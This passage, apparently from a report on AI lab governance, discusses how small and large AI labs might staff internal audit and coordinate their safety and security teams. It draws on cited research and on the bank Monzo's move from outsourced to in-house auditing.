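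Small labs will also struggle to staff an audit office because, as Schuett found, few candidates know both AI and auditing. He suggests that a research lab without an audit team give the job to at least one person, and that large technology companies add AI specialists to the teams they already have. A small lab could instead hire an outside firm, which is quick, but Gomez and colleagues warn that this means sharing the most sensitive information outside the company. They prefer an audit chief on staff who brings in outside specialists when necessary and controls what those specialists see.

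A large lab can afford two offices and an audit team, but has more trouble coordinating its teams. If it has six safety teams and five security teams, there are 30 pairs of safety and security teams that might need to talk. Merging the departments leaves all 30 pairs in place and gives the new head more people to supervise. A few permanent staff who know both fields and run the joint review would probably help more.

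The right design may therefore change as a lab grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal auditing in 2018, later shared the work with outside firms, and by 2024 did most of it in-house. This shows that a company can change its arrangements in stages, but not that doing so made the bank safer. AI labs may have to change faster. Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, according to Gomez and colleagues, and such growth creates new teams and reporting lines before the next annual audit.
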